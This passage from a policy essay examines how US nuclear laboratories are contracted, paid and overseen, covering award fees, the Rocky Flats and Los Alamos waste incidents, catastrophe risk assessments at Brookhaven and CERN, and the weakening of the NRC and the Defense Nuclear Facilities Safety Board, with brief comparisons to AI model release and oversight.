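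Extensions can also shelter an operator from competition for many years. According to the table of contracts in DOE Office of Science's *Management and Operating (M&O) Contracts*, Iowa State University won the contract to run Ames Laboratory in 2007, earned all fifteen available extra years, and then received five more without a competition. Its contract now runs to the end of 2031.

### Who pays for an accident

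A contractor might refuse to run a nuclear laboratory if it had to insure itself against a nuclear disaster. Since the late 1950s, the Price-Anderson Act has had the government *indemnify* its nuclear contractors, which means the government pays claims for injuries and property damage caused by a nuclear accident, even if the contractor was grossly negligent. In 2005 Congress set the limit at $10 billion per accident, to rise with inflation, and in 2024 it extended the scheme to the end of 2065.

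Indemnity removes one of a company's main reasons to be careful, so Congress added another in 1988. It allowed the Department of Energy to impose civil penalties on indemnified contractors that broke nuclear safety rules. But it exempted seven named operators, including the University of California, the University of Chicago, Princeton, the nonprofit research organisation Battelle, and AT&T, which was included because it ran Sandia. Supporters of the exemption argued that a university earning little or nothing from a laboratory would give it up rather than risk its own funds.

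As a result, the operators of some of the country's most hazardous laboratories could break a safety rule without paying a fine. Congress ended the exemption in 2005 for contracts signed after the change. Nonprofit operators can now be fined, but only up to the total fees they earn under the contract in a year, so their endowments are not at risk.

The department can also take back part or all of a year's fee after a serious failure, under a contract clause on the "conditional payment of fee". It can do this regardless of the operator's ratings for the rest of its work.

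### Rocky Flats

The Rocky Flats plant near Denver made plutonium *pits*, the cores of nuclear warheads. Rockwell International, an aerospace company, took over its operation from Dow Chemical in 1975. Rockwell delivered the pits the government wanted, and the Department of Energy paid the company more than $20 million in award fees in roughly the three years before 1989.

On 6 June 1989 agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, which another part of the federal government owned and supervised, to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Later that year, congressional auditors reported that the award fees had not adequately reflected the plant's environmental, safety and health problems. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten violations of hazardous-waste and clean-water laws and paid a fine of $18.5 million, which was less than it had collected in award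 fees. Prosecutors charged no individuals at Rockwell or the department.

The fee had worked in the sense that Rockwell produced what the department paid for. The department had given production more weight than safety, and its own officials, who were meant to catch lapses by Rockwell, largely shared that preference. Hart and colleagues worry about a different failure, in which a contractor cuts quality without the government's knowledge.

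Energy Secretary James Watkins responded within weeks by ordering that at least 51% of award fees depend on environmental, safety and health performance. Further reforms included a 1991 rule making contractors liable for negligence, which the department later weakened considerably, and a general overhaul of its contracts in 1994.

Owners of nearby land sued Rockwell and Dow in 1990 over plutonium contamination. The companies did not settle until 2016. The $375 million settlement was about twenty times Rockwell's criminal fine, and the federal government paid it under the indemnity.

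### Los Alamos under three operators

The University of California ran Los Alamos alone for more than sixty years, in later years for less than $10 million a year. After a series of scandals over purchasing and missing classified computer disks, the government opened the contract to competition. In December 2005 it chose Los Alamos National Security (LANS), which POGO's *Nuclear Contractor's Award Fee Slashed by 90 Percent* describes as a for-profit partnership between the university and the engineering company Bechtel. LANS, which also had two smaller industrial partners, took over in June 2006.

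The government expected more businesslike management. NNSA's *FY 2009 Performance Evaluation Report* (2009) describes the new contract as a change of philosophy, under which the agency would specify what it wanted but not how to do it. The contract was also much more generous. For fiscal 2008, NNSA (2008) awarded LANS a fixed fee of about $22 million, $41.5 million of a possible $51.3 million in performance fees, and a one-year contract extension.

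Fees were only part of the extra cost. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, which also designs nuclear weapons, went through a similar change in 2007. A National Academies committee estimated that the change had raised Livermore's overheads by $70 million, while the laboratory's director at the time put the increase at $130 million. Livermore received $1.153 billion in fiscal 2010, so even the lower estimate is about 6% of its funding. The committee warned that costs before and after the change were hard to compare.

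On 14 February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst in the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, a repository about 2,150 feet underground in New Mexico. Workers had packed plutonium-contaminated nitrate salts with an organic cat litter, and the mixture reacted. Radiation reached the surface. The repository stayed shut for nearly three years, so other weapons sites had to store the waste they would have sent there.

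NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report* (2014) shows how an award-fee system handles such a disaster. Los Alamos had completed all 127 of its main weapons milestones, and NNSA rated its weapons work and other national security work "Very Good", its science and leadership "Satisfactory", and its operations "Unsatisfactory". On those five ratings alone, LANS could have kept a good part of its fee.

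The department imposed its separate sanction for serious failures, declaring a "first-degree performance failure" and cutting the fee to $6.25 million out of a possible $63.4 million (Los Angeles Times, 2015, *Los Alamos lab contractor loses $57 million over nuclear waste accident*). The advocacy group Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2014) put the fixed part of that year's fee at $17 million, so LANS lost much of the money it would normally have received regardless of its rating.

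NNSA also shortened LANS's contract. It refused a new extension and withdrew one it had already granted, which moved the end date up to 2017, according to Physics Today's *NNSA cuts funding for LANL contractor* (2015). Until then, extensions had been close to automatic. Nuclear Watch points out that NNSA had granted one of them by waiver even though LANS had scored below the required 80%.

Although the penalty was large for LANS, it was small compared with the damage. Reopening the repository cost the government hundreds of millions of dollars, and the Department of Energy also agreed to pay for about $74 million of road, water and other projects to settle New Mexico's claims. In its evaluation, NNSA described the failures in waste management as "self-disclosed". An operator that loses 90% of its fee after disclosing its failures may be less willing to disclose them in future.

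LANS stayed on a little longer than planned while NNSA held another competition. Triad National Security, a nonprofit set up by Battelle, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California, took over in November 2018. It was still the operator in March 2026, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *National Nuclear Security Administration’s Management and Operating Contractors Generally Classified Subcontracts* (2026).

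These changes show that the government can replace the operator of a weapons laboratory twice in thirteen years and keep the laboratory running. The return to a nonprofit operator does not show that the profit motive failed. The university lost the sole contract because of its own poor management, and it has been a partner in every operator since. The old buildings and most of the staff stayed through both changes. A nonprofit could also have made the packing mistake that caused the waste accident.

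### The case against award fees

In the year of the waste accident, a panel Congress had set up to study the weapons complex concluded that award fees did more harm than good. Its chairmen were Norman Augustine, a former head of Lockheed Martin, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral. Mies (2016), in *Report of the Congressional Advisory Panel*, told a House committee that the fees had diverted a great deal of energy and money from the actual work. The panel wanted fixed fees that would pay operators fairly for their investment and for the risk to their finances and reputations, with longer contracts as the main reward for good performance.

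Its reasoning concerned the relationship between the government and its contractors. If a contractor's fee depends on a rating, the government must collect evidence for the rating, and the contractor must spend time producing it. Exchange Monitor's *Governance Panel Calls for NNSA Move Back Under DOE* reports that the panel found award fees had contributed to detailed oversight of individual transactions. Mies said the partnership had become distant and occasionally hostile, and he thought this had made the laboratories less valuable as frank advisers. He also admitted that little of this was new, since many of the about fifty earlier studies available to the panel had similar findings.

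Barela and colleagues reached the same view eight years later after more than 250 interviews. They found that the award fee did not motivate most of the workforce or the most senior leaders of the laboratories and plants. The parent companies' boards did care about it, and their wish for a good score could distract a site's leaders from the leaders' own priorities. At all but one of the organisations, senior leaders thought the parent companies brought no substantial or lasting benefit. The only clear advantage the reviewers heard of was that more companies bid for the contracts.

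They also had doubts about replacing operators too often. Interviewees said that a competition takes up leaders' attention for about two years, and that 70 to 120 people at each site must either leave or compete for their own jobs. Others turn down promotion to avoid being in that group. The review recommended five-year contracts, extended five years at a time for good performance.

An obvious weakness of this evidence is that many of those interviewed work for the organisations that NNSA rates, and people seldom like having their pay depend on a grade. Operators complained that the evaluations were subjective and focused too much on the latest incident, but after an event like the one in 2014 the public might want that focus. A fixed fee would also have left NNSA with less money to withhold, unless the contract kept its clause on serious failures.

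NNSA has not followed the advice. Jill Hruby, its administrator at the time, told Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor that she had read the review but had not made up her mind. The agency was still using award fees with its operators in fiscal 2025.

### When contractors check themselves

The department cannot watch 100,000 people, so it relies on contractors to find and report their own problems. Each contractor must have an *assurance system*, a set of procedures for inspecting its work, ranking the faults it finds and correcting them. The government is then supposed to inspect contractors with weak systems more than those with strong ones.

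The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how this works under three contracts for cleaning up old nuclear sites. These contracts are similar to the laboratory contracts and carry the same requirement. GAO's *DOE Contracting* (August 2026) found that officials at two of the sites, Idaho and Hanford, in Washington state, had declared the contractors' systems effective without defining "effective".

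Results at two sites were less reassuring. At Hanford, the contractor reviewed 33 of its most serious recorded issues and found that it had improperly closed and poorly documented 13 of them. Idaho had 15 incidents in eight months that could have overexposed workers to radiation, some because people were not wearing dosimeters, the badges that measure their dose. An official there said the system could be called effective because it spotted the trend, or ineffective because it took 15 incidents to do so.

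A separate contractor handles the clean-up at Los Alamos. In 2023, so many workers there lacked proper qualifications that work stopped and waste disposal fell 90 days behind. In its own review that year, the contractor found that managers had pressed staff to class problems as minor. Yet in its fee assessment for the same year, the government listed the handling of such problems as a strength.

GAO found no evidence that any of the three contractors had lost money because of a weak assurance system during fiscal 2022 to 2024. Officials told the auditors that contractors have an interest in presenting favourable figures. The clean-up office's headquarters had not carried out its planned assessments of its field offices since 2020, and because it is short of staff, it expects to rely even more on the contractors' systems. The department accepted all four of GAO's recommendations, including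 one to write clear expectations and consequences into the contracts.

GAO did not choose these three cases at random, so they may not be typical. But it has had the department's contract management on its list of high-risk government activities since 1990, and its other recent work also found problems. GAO's *Additional Steps Needed to Improve Cost Estimates for Fixed Price Subcontracts* (2025) concluded that no NNSA operator's policy substantially met all twelve steps for a reliable estimate of construction costs. In a review of NNSA's major building projects, GAO reported that delays and overruns often coincided with poor project management by the operators, though suppliers' failures and rising prices also contributed.

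### A shutdown at Fort Detrick

A government may depend on contractors even in a laboratory it operates itself. The Integrated Research Facility at Fort Detrick in Maryland studies Ebola and other deadly viruses at the highest level of biological containment. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a federal institute, operates it with a mix of federal and contract staff, so it is not strictly a government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) facility.

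On 29 April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services halted all work there in what it called a safety stand-down. The Office of Representative Elfreth said the reported cause was trouble among contract staff that had compromised safety procedures. Baltimore Fishbowl, a local news site, reported allegations that someone had deliberately damaged protective equipment during a personal dispute between researchers. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a Senate committee in May that the FBI was investigating.

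The government controlled the building and the operation, so it could stop the work at once without waiting for a contract to run out. By March 2026, it had lifted the stand-down and moved the facility to a different division of the institute. That month, three members of Congress from Maryland sent eleven questions to Kennedy and the director of the National Institutes of Health. According to their letter, published by the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2026), the incident happened on 10 March 2025, seven weeks before the shutdown. The legislators still wanted to know when the facility had reopened, what the FBI had found, whether any safety procedures had changed and what had happened to the 168 people who worked there. They were also worried by reports that the institute was giving less priority to biodefence.

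In Bovens's terms, the legislators were a forum that could ask questions but had trouble getting answers. A government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO) laboratory would at least have had to give the public a performance evaluation at the end of the year.

### What a fee can and cannot buy

A fee works best when it is tied to things both sides can see and count. NNSA can tell whether Los Alamos met its 127 milestones, and Rockwell could count pits. A fee also attracts bidders, which gives the government alternatives when it wants to replace an operator. The government can also withdraw the fee, as it did in 2014, to show displeasure quickly and publicly without going to court.

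Safety is harder to reward through a fee because for most of the year there is nothing to observe. A rater has to judge a laboratory's care from paperwork, much of which comes from the laboratory. Basing the fee on a low number of reported problems rewards people for not reporting them, while basing it on a high number rewards trivial reports. GAO's auditors heard of one contractor that ranked a problem as less serious than officials thought it was, and of another that ranked a problem as more serious.

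The fee a contractor can lose also does not grow with the size of the accident. LANS lost about $57 million in 2014, which would have been 57% of the harm from a $100 million accident but only about 0.6% of the harm from a $10 billion one. A contractor can also lose future years of the contract, but that loss is limited too, and the indemnity covers third parties' claims. Like the reactor owners whom Dubin and Rothwell studied, the operator therefore has too little financial reason to guard against the worst accidents. To prevent those, the government must rely on its power to approve the work beforehand and on the professional standards of the people who do it.

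None of these payments was designed to influence whether a dangerous result is published, because the operator seldom makes that decision. Triad, for example, would earn nothing extra by releasing a warhead design. A company that sells access to an AI model does make money from release. The American laboratories offer a way to remove that financial incentive by leaving the decision to the government, which has its own reasons both for secrecy and for going ahead.

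## Judging the risk of a catastrophe in one's own laboratory

At least three times, physicists have had to work out whether their own project might destroy life on Earth. Each project was public, and the people who understood the danger best wanted to go ahead. These cases test the third premise of the argument for public control, that public bodies can judge a hazard competently and without bias.

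### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might fuse light atoms in the air or sea, as Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set The World On Fire* (2023) recounts. The energy released might then heat the neighbouring air until it fused too, spreading the reaction around the planet. Teller worked on the problem with his colleague Emil Konopinski. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, recalled in 1991 that physicists had ruled out the danger before the first test in July 1945, according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

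The best-known written analysis, report LA-602 by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin, dates from August 1946, a year after the test. The physicists compared the rates at which hot air gains and loses energy. It gains energy when nitrogen nuclei collide and fuse, and loses energy when electrons give off radiation, most of which escapes. The reaction can spread only if each new region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. The physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger, for example by assuming that nitrogen nuclei fuse very easily, and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature.

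The physicists called the ratio of energy losses to gains the "safety factor". It shrank as the air got hotter, and fell below three at around 100 billion degrees. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken far bigger bombs than those under consideration, and in a large volume of hot air the electrons would lose energy even faster. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they admitted a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and they called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

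Teller thought the uncertainty had been greater at the time of the first test. In October 1945 he told the physicist Enrico Fermi that their conclusions had then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

It is unclear who accepted the risk. The writer Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists, had decided to stop the tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, doubts in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that any meaningful calculation could have produced such a number. Kent asked Bethe about it in 2000, and Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too large. But Compton apparently never corrected Buck, so Kent infers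 that Compton did consider a risk of about that size acceptable in wartime.

Secrecy kept almost everyone else from objecting, and there seems to be no surviving record of the scientists raising the question with civilian leaders. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, objected in 1946 before an underwater test he feared might start a fusion reaction in the sea. He admitted he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running even the slightest risk was weak. His warning reached General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, though it is unclear whether it changed anything. Bridgman worried most that the public would turn against science if it learned the safety argument had been flimsy.

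### Strange matter on Long Island

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, which the US government owns and a contractor runs, was preparing to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The machine smashes gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light to recreate the matter that existed just after the Big Bang. A reader of *Scientific American* asked whether it might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but that it might conceivably make "strangelets", tiny lumps of an unknown form of matter.

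Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, describes what followed. Wilczek had called a disaster implausible, but his remark set off a wave of press inquiries. Brookhaven's director then asked him and three other physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss, to report on the danger. The revised version of their report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, considers three possibilities:

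- **A black hole.** The collider might create an object that swallows the matter around it. The team calculated that gravity in the collisions would be at least 22 orders of magnitude too weak to rival the nuclear force.
- **A change in empty space.** The vacuum may not be in its most stable state, and a violent collision might tip it into another one. The change would spread through the universe at the speed of light.
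- **A strangelet.** A lump of "strange matter" might convert every nucleus it touched into more of the same, until the Earth became a dense ball about 100 metres across.

The team gave most attention to strangelets, which are small lumps of strange matter. They could cause a disaster only if strange matter were stable in bulk, the lumps lasted long enough, the collider could make them, and they had a negative charge, because positively charged lumps would repel ordinary nuclei. The team considered each condition unlikely.

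They also argued that similar collisions had already happened in nature without causing a catastrophe. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei that collide with one another and with the surfaces of moons. An earlier calculation had found about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, while the collider would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ in its lifetime. Since none of the natural collisions had destroyed the vacuum, the team put the risk of the collider doing so below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Iron nuclei had also struck iron on the Moon about 10²⁸ times at the energies of an older Brookhaven accelerator without destroying the Moon.

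The comparison with the Moon requires several assumptions. A cosmic ray hits stationary lunar rock, so any strangelet produced would move fast and might break up before doing damage. The collider's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Nobody had directly measured nuclei much heavier than iron in cosmic rays at the highest relevant energies, so the team had to extrapolate.

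Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, avoided the problem of speed by considering collisions between cosmic rays in space. Some of these collisions would produce slow strangelets, which would drift into newly forming stars and make them explode. Exploding stars are rare, so dangerous strangelets must be rarer still. But this argument fails if strangelets last long enough to do harm on Earth but decay before they reach a star.

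Jaffe and his co-authors replied that such loopholes weakened the evidence for safety without making a disaster more likely, and that physical theory ruled out a disaster anyway. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), Kent found more loopholes but agreed that they did not affect the theoretical arguments.

### How small a risk is small enough?

In the first version of its report, the Brookhaven team used its most cautious assumptions to set an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth, and wrote that this left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent was astonished, because with six billion people alive, a risk that large would have meant 600,000 expected deaths. He stressed that the figure was an upper limit and that the true risk could be zero, but an upper limit can reassure people by itself only if it is low enough.

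He later guessed how such able physicists had gone wrong. If the collider were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero. But if the collider's chance of causing a disaster were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of dangerous strangelets on the Moon would be about one, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be 37%. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster but is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

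The CERN team made a similar mistake. Their main upper limit on the risk of catastrophe was 2 in 100 million over the collider's planned ten years, but they concluded that it would be safe to run for 500 million years. That is 50 million times as long, so the upper limit on the risk over that period would be about 100%.

Kent compared these limits with British policy on radioactive waste. As he read it, the policy did not tolerate an annual risk above one in a million of killing about five people. Scaling that up to the world's population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. If one also counts the roughly 10¹⁷ people who might live during the next billion years, the limit falls to 10⁻²².

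The Brookhaven team responded by refining their calculation, which cut the highest limit to 1 in 100,000. They also removed the word "comfortable" and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. Their case now depended mainly on theory. Alvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN team, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But this is a standard way to compare risks, and without a measure like it he had no basis for calling his own limit safe.

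People at both laboratories also discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion per year. Kent objected that nobody would excuse an industry for killing 10,000 bystanders a year on the grounds that everyone dies eventually. He took more seriously the objection that he had left out the benefits of research, which might one day save many lives. If applied strictly, his limits on acceptable risk could wrongly block useful experiments. He acknowledged that some might be delayed or lost, but thought more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could have substantially lowered Brookhaven's upper limits on the estimated risk.

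The collider started in 2000 and caused no catastrophe, as the reviewers had predicted, but that outcome would have been almost certain even if the risk had been 1 in 10,000. Kent understood that the government had authorised the experiments partly because of the original report. He knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek new approval after the revision, and in April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the old version. According to Johnson, the laboratory had upgraded the collider and extended its programme by 2016 without a new safety assessment.

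### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the risk if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the total risk is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Each product is the risk in one situation multiplied by the chance of being in that situation. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe if it is. Then

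P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Making the original estimate smaller would therefore hardly lower the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist, once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster. Even with that estimate, the total would still be about one in a million under the same assumptions about flaws.

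Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation. In 1954 the Los Alamos designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected an explosion equivalent to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues also estimate that the CERN team's argument about Brookhaven had around 30 steps. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error.

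Reviewers had missed that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because people can only observe a planet that has survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected for this in 2005, five years after the collider started running, and still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is harmless. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism for disaster, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to be dangerous. A more serious problem is that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is if the safety argument fails. Strangelets may not exist even if a paper about them contains an arithmetical error, so even a one-in-a-thousand estimate of that likelihood could be much too high. The formula is therefore better for finding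 weaknesses in a safety case than for calculating the true risk, including when it is applied to the risk reports that AI developers write about their own models.

A flaw in one argument matters less if a second, independent argument supports the same conclusion. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, both will fail only one time in a million, and the total risk in the example drops to about two in a billion. The arguments must actually be independent, though. Kent warned that Brookhaven's theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments shared some assumptions, so one mistake might undermine both.

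### Who judged, and who could refuse

The question of black holes came up again with CERN's Large Hadron Collider, which can reach much higher energies than Brookhaven's machine. CERN used cosmic rays to argue against any danger from strangelets, a change in the vacuum, or magnetic monopoles, which are also hypothetical particles. For black holes, Mangano and Steven Giddings published a more detailed analysis in 2008. They argued that several theories predict that tiny black holes would evaporate almost immediately. Even if they did not, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth without destroying it. Stable, neutral black holes would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

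Ord and colleagues praised this layered approach because each part covers a possible failure of the one before, but they didn't think it should settle the matter. They noted that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of disaster if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They wanted a group with expertise beyond physics to examine such numbers.

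The reviewers had a stake in the answer. Jaffe called the safety question at Brookhaven absurd and said the director had taken it up because ignoring it would have damaged the laboratory's reputation. The CERN physicists who declared Brookhaven's collider safe worked for a laboratory that was planning a similar experiment. In 2008, according to Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Mangano told an Oxford conference that most of CERN's member governments were "desperately waiting for the right opportunity to shut down the place". The physicists therefore had reason to check a reassuring result less carefully than an alarming one, and the mistakes Kent found all made the experiments look safer. None of this shows that they were dishonest or that their conclusions were wrong.

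The bodies that could refuse the projects also sponsored them. The Department of Energy owned Brookhaven, and CERN's member states governed it through a council in which each had one vote. Outsiders could only go to court, where they had little chance. CERN has legal immunity in its host countries, and in 2008 a federal court in Hawaii dismissed a suit against the American government over the Large Hadron Collider for lack of jurisdiction.

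American law offers little protection even against a purely American experiment. As Johnson explains, people can sue federal agencies for some injuries, but not over decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion, and the remedy is money after the damage is done. The main statute on judicial review of agencies deals mostly with how they make rules and decide cases, and barely covers experiments that an agency runs itself.

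A court that did hear such a case would struggle to decide it. A judge considering a temporary ban normally weighs the harm that each side might suffer, but Johnson argues that this method does not work when one side alleges that the world could end. The physics is too difficult for a judge to check, and every qualified witness has a personal interest, either in protecting a scientific career or in preventing a black hole that could kill them.

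Johnson proposes that judges examine the people and methods behind a safety assessment, looking for weak theoretical foundations, faulty work, neglect, and signs of bias or outside influence. This could lead to wrongful withholding, since a judge might halt a harmless experiment if its defenders had been careless. But a judge could have asked, without knowing any particle physics, why Brookhaven's reviewers were comfortable with a 1 in 10,000 limit on the risk of destroying the Earth.

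## Separating the safety judgement from the pressure to proceed

At Brookhaven, the body that could have refused the experiment also sponsored it. Governments have tried several ways of giving the safety judgement to someone other than the sponsor.

Four tests show how independent an overseer is. Its *appointment* is separate if people outside the project it oversees choose its members and decide whether they stay. Its *budget* is separate if the project's managers cannot cut it. It has *access* if it can see whatever it thinks it needs without the project's permission. It has the *power to stop* if it can halt the work as well as criticise it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models, does not have this power. A public overseer of a public project will never fully pass all four tests, because the same president and legislature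 usually have authority over both.

### A regulator that also promoted

In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private industry and made the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) responsible for both encouraging the industry and regulating its safety. The AEC tried to protect the public without imposing requirements that would hold back growth, according to *History*, an account by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the safety work.

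The two jobs soon conflicted. In 1964 the commission asked scientists at Brookhaven to update a 1957 study of what a severe reactor accident could do. Reactors had grown much larger since then, and the new estimates were far worse. The commission did not publish them, and the papers came out only in 1973.

Another dispute was about the emergency systems that flood a reactor's core with water if a cooling pipe breaks. In small-scale tests in Idaho around 1970, most of the emergency water escaped through the break without reaching the mock core. The regulatory staff wanted more research, but the commission's reactor development division controlled the money and gave priority to a new type of reactor. At public hearings that began in 1972, scientists from the commission's own laboratories said they doubted the official calculations.

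The regulators could refuse a licence, so they had some power to stop a project. But they answered to the same commissioners as the promoters and depended on the promoters for research.

On 11 October 1974, President Gerald Ford signed a law splitting the Atomic Energy Commission into two agencies, which opened on 19 January 1975, as Wellock and Boyle (2025) record in an official history. One, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), is led by five commissioners and regulates civilian nuclear safety. The other took over weapons work and the development of nuclear power, and became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

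The new regulator did use its power to shut plants down. In March 1979 it ordered five reactors to shut down because of errors in calculating whether their pipes would withstand an earthquake. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. However, the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident found in 1979 that some of the old promotional attitude had survived at the NRC. Many of the NRC's staff had come from the Atomic Energy Commission and did not change their habits immediately.

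A government can also weaken a separate regulator later. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said the president had given no cause. At a Senate hearing on the fiscal 2027 budget, another commissioner said the NRC had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59. The White House had proposed cutting the agency's funding by 8.1%. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* also reports that the NRC plans to rely on Department of Energy test data when it reviews some new reactors. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, promised there would be no rubber-stamping and said it made no sense to repeat tests another agency had already done. But he did not directly say how the NRC would check the data, some of which would come from the agency that promotes the reactors.

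### A board that can only advise

The 1974 split left out the weapons plants. The Energy Secretary is still legally both "operator and regulator" of the country's defence nuclear facilities (Sosson, 2026, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board*). Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988 to watch over the plants, as concern about their safety grew.

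The board has its own budget from Congress and inspectors living near five sites. The president appoints its members and the Senate confirms them. It can investigate, demand reports and make formal recommendations, but it cannot order anyone to do anything. The Energy Secretary must respond to each recommendation and may reject it.

The department has a mixed record of responding to the board. In a 2019 recommendation, the board warned that a serious accident at the Savannah River Site's tritium plants, such as a fire after an earthquake, could expose nearby workers to large doses of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. The department rejected the recommendation. The board then asked for a yearly progress report, and the department missed the one due in April 2026. In 2021 the department accepted a recommendation to strengthen its nuclear safety rules, but five years later it had still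 not delivered some of the work it had promised the board.

Even a board that only advises needs access to information and facilities. In 2018 the department issued Order 140.1, which limited what its staff and contractors had to share with the board. The board's technical director said the order could cut the number of facilities open to the board by about 70%, Defense Daily reported. The department denied trying to keep the board out, Exchange Monitor reported, but it believed the law let it exclude facilities that could not threaten the public. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) concluded that the order contained restrictions not in the law. Congress amended the law to protect the board's access, and in 2022 the department and the board signed an agreement on how to cooperate.

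The dispute returned on 10 March 2026, when two senior officials, including Sosson, told the department's field offices not to give the board draft safety standards or records of internal deliberations. Staff who thought a request might fall outside the board's authority were to withhold the information and refer the matter to headquarters. The officials argued that the board could advise but not direct operations, that its remit excluded the safety of the weapons themselves, and that the president and the secretary needed to deliberate in private.

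In its reply to the secretary, DNFSB (2026) agreed that it does not oversee weapon design. But it pointed out that the law entitles it to the information that "the Board considers necessary", including information about weapons. It also noted that in 2020 Congress forbade it to publish deliberative information, a rule that would be pointless if the board could not see such information. The board seems to have the better legal argument. In any case, an overseer fails the access test if the organisation it oversees can decide which of the overseer's questions are legitimate.

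The restrictions have already stopped some of the board's work. At Pantex, workers use electrical testers on nuclear explosives, and a fault could send stray current into a weapon. The board began reviewing the testers' safety, but NNSA suspended cooperation in March while it considered whether the review was within the board's jurisdiction. NNSA also granted two Pantex projects permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety requirements, then refused to show the board the supporting technical reviews because they were for internal use.

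A year earlier, Summers (2025), then the board's acting chairman, had told Congress that the secretary had not denied any of the board's written requests in the previous six months. DNFSB (2026) counted eight explicit refusals and many unanswered requests in the first half of 2026, and called the board's access problems the worst in its history. The problems were continuing in November, when Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board was being kept from information about the Nevada site, where NNSA conducts underground experiments with nuclear materials.

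By then the board had barely any members. It should have five and needs three for a quorum. It lost its quorum in October 2023, and again in January 2025 when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired and left two members, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Thomas Summers left when his term ended in October 2025. The same 2020 defence law that protected the board's access also stopped members, in most cases, from staying on until a successor arrives. Patricia Lee has been the only member since Summers left, and her term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025).

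Before leaving, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to demand reports from the department. The Spokesman-Review reported that GAO had warned the agency could in effect give only nonbinding advice after a year without a quorum, a point it reached in January 2026. Unlike such advice, a formal recommendation requires an answer from the secretary, who can still reject it. In a briefing that November, the Arms Control Association, which published *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026), said that the White House had still not nominated enough members.

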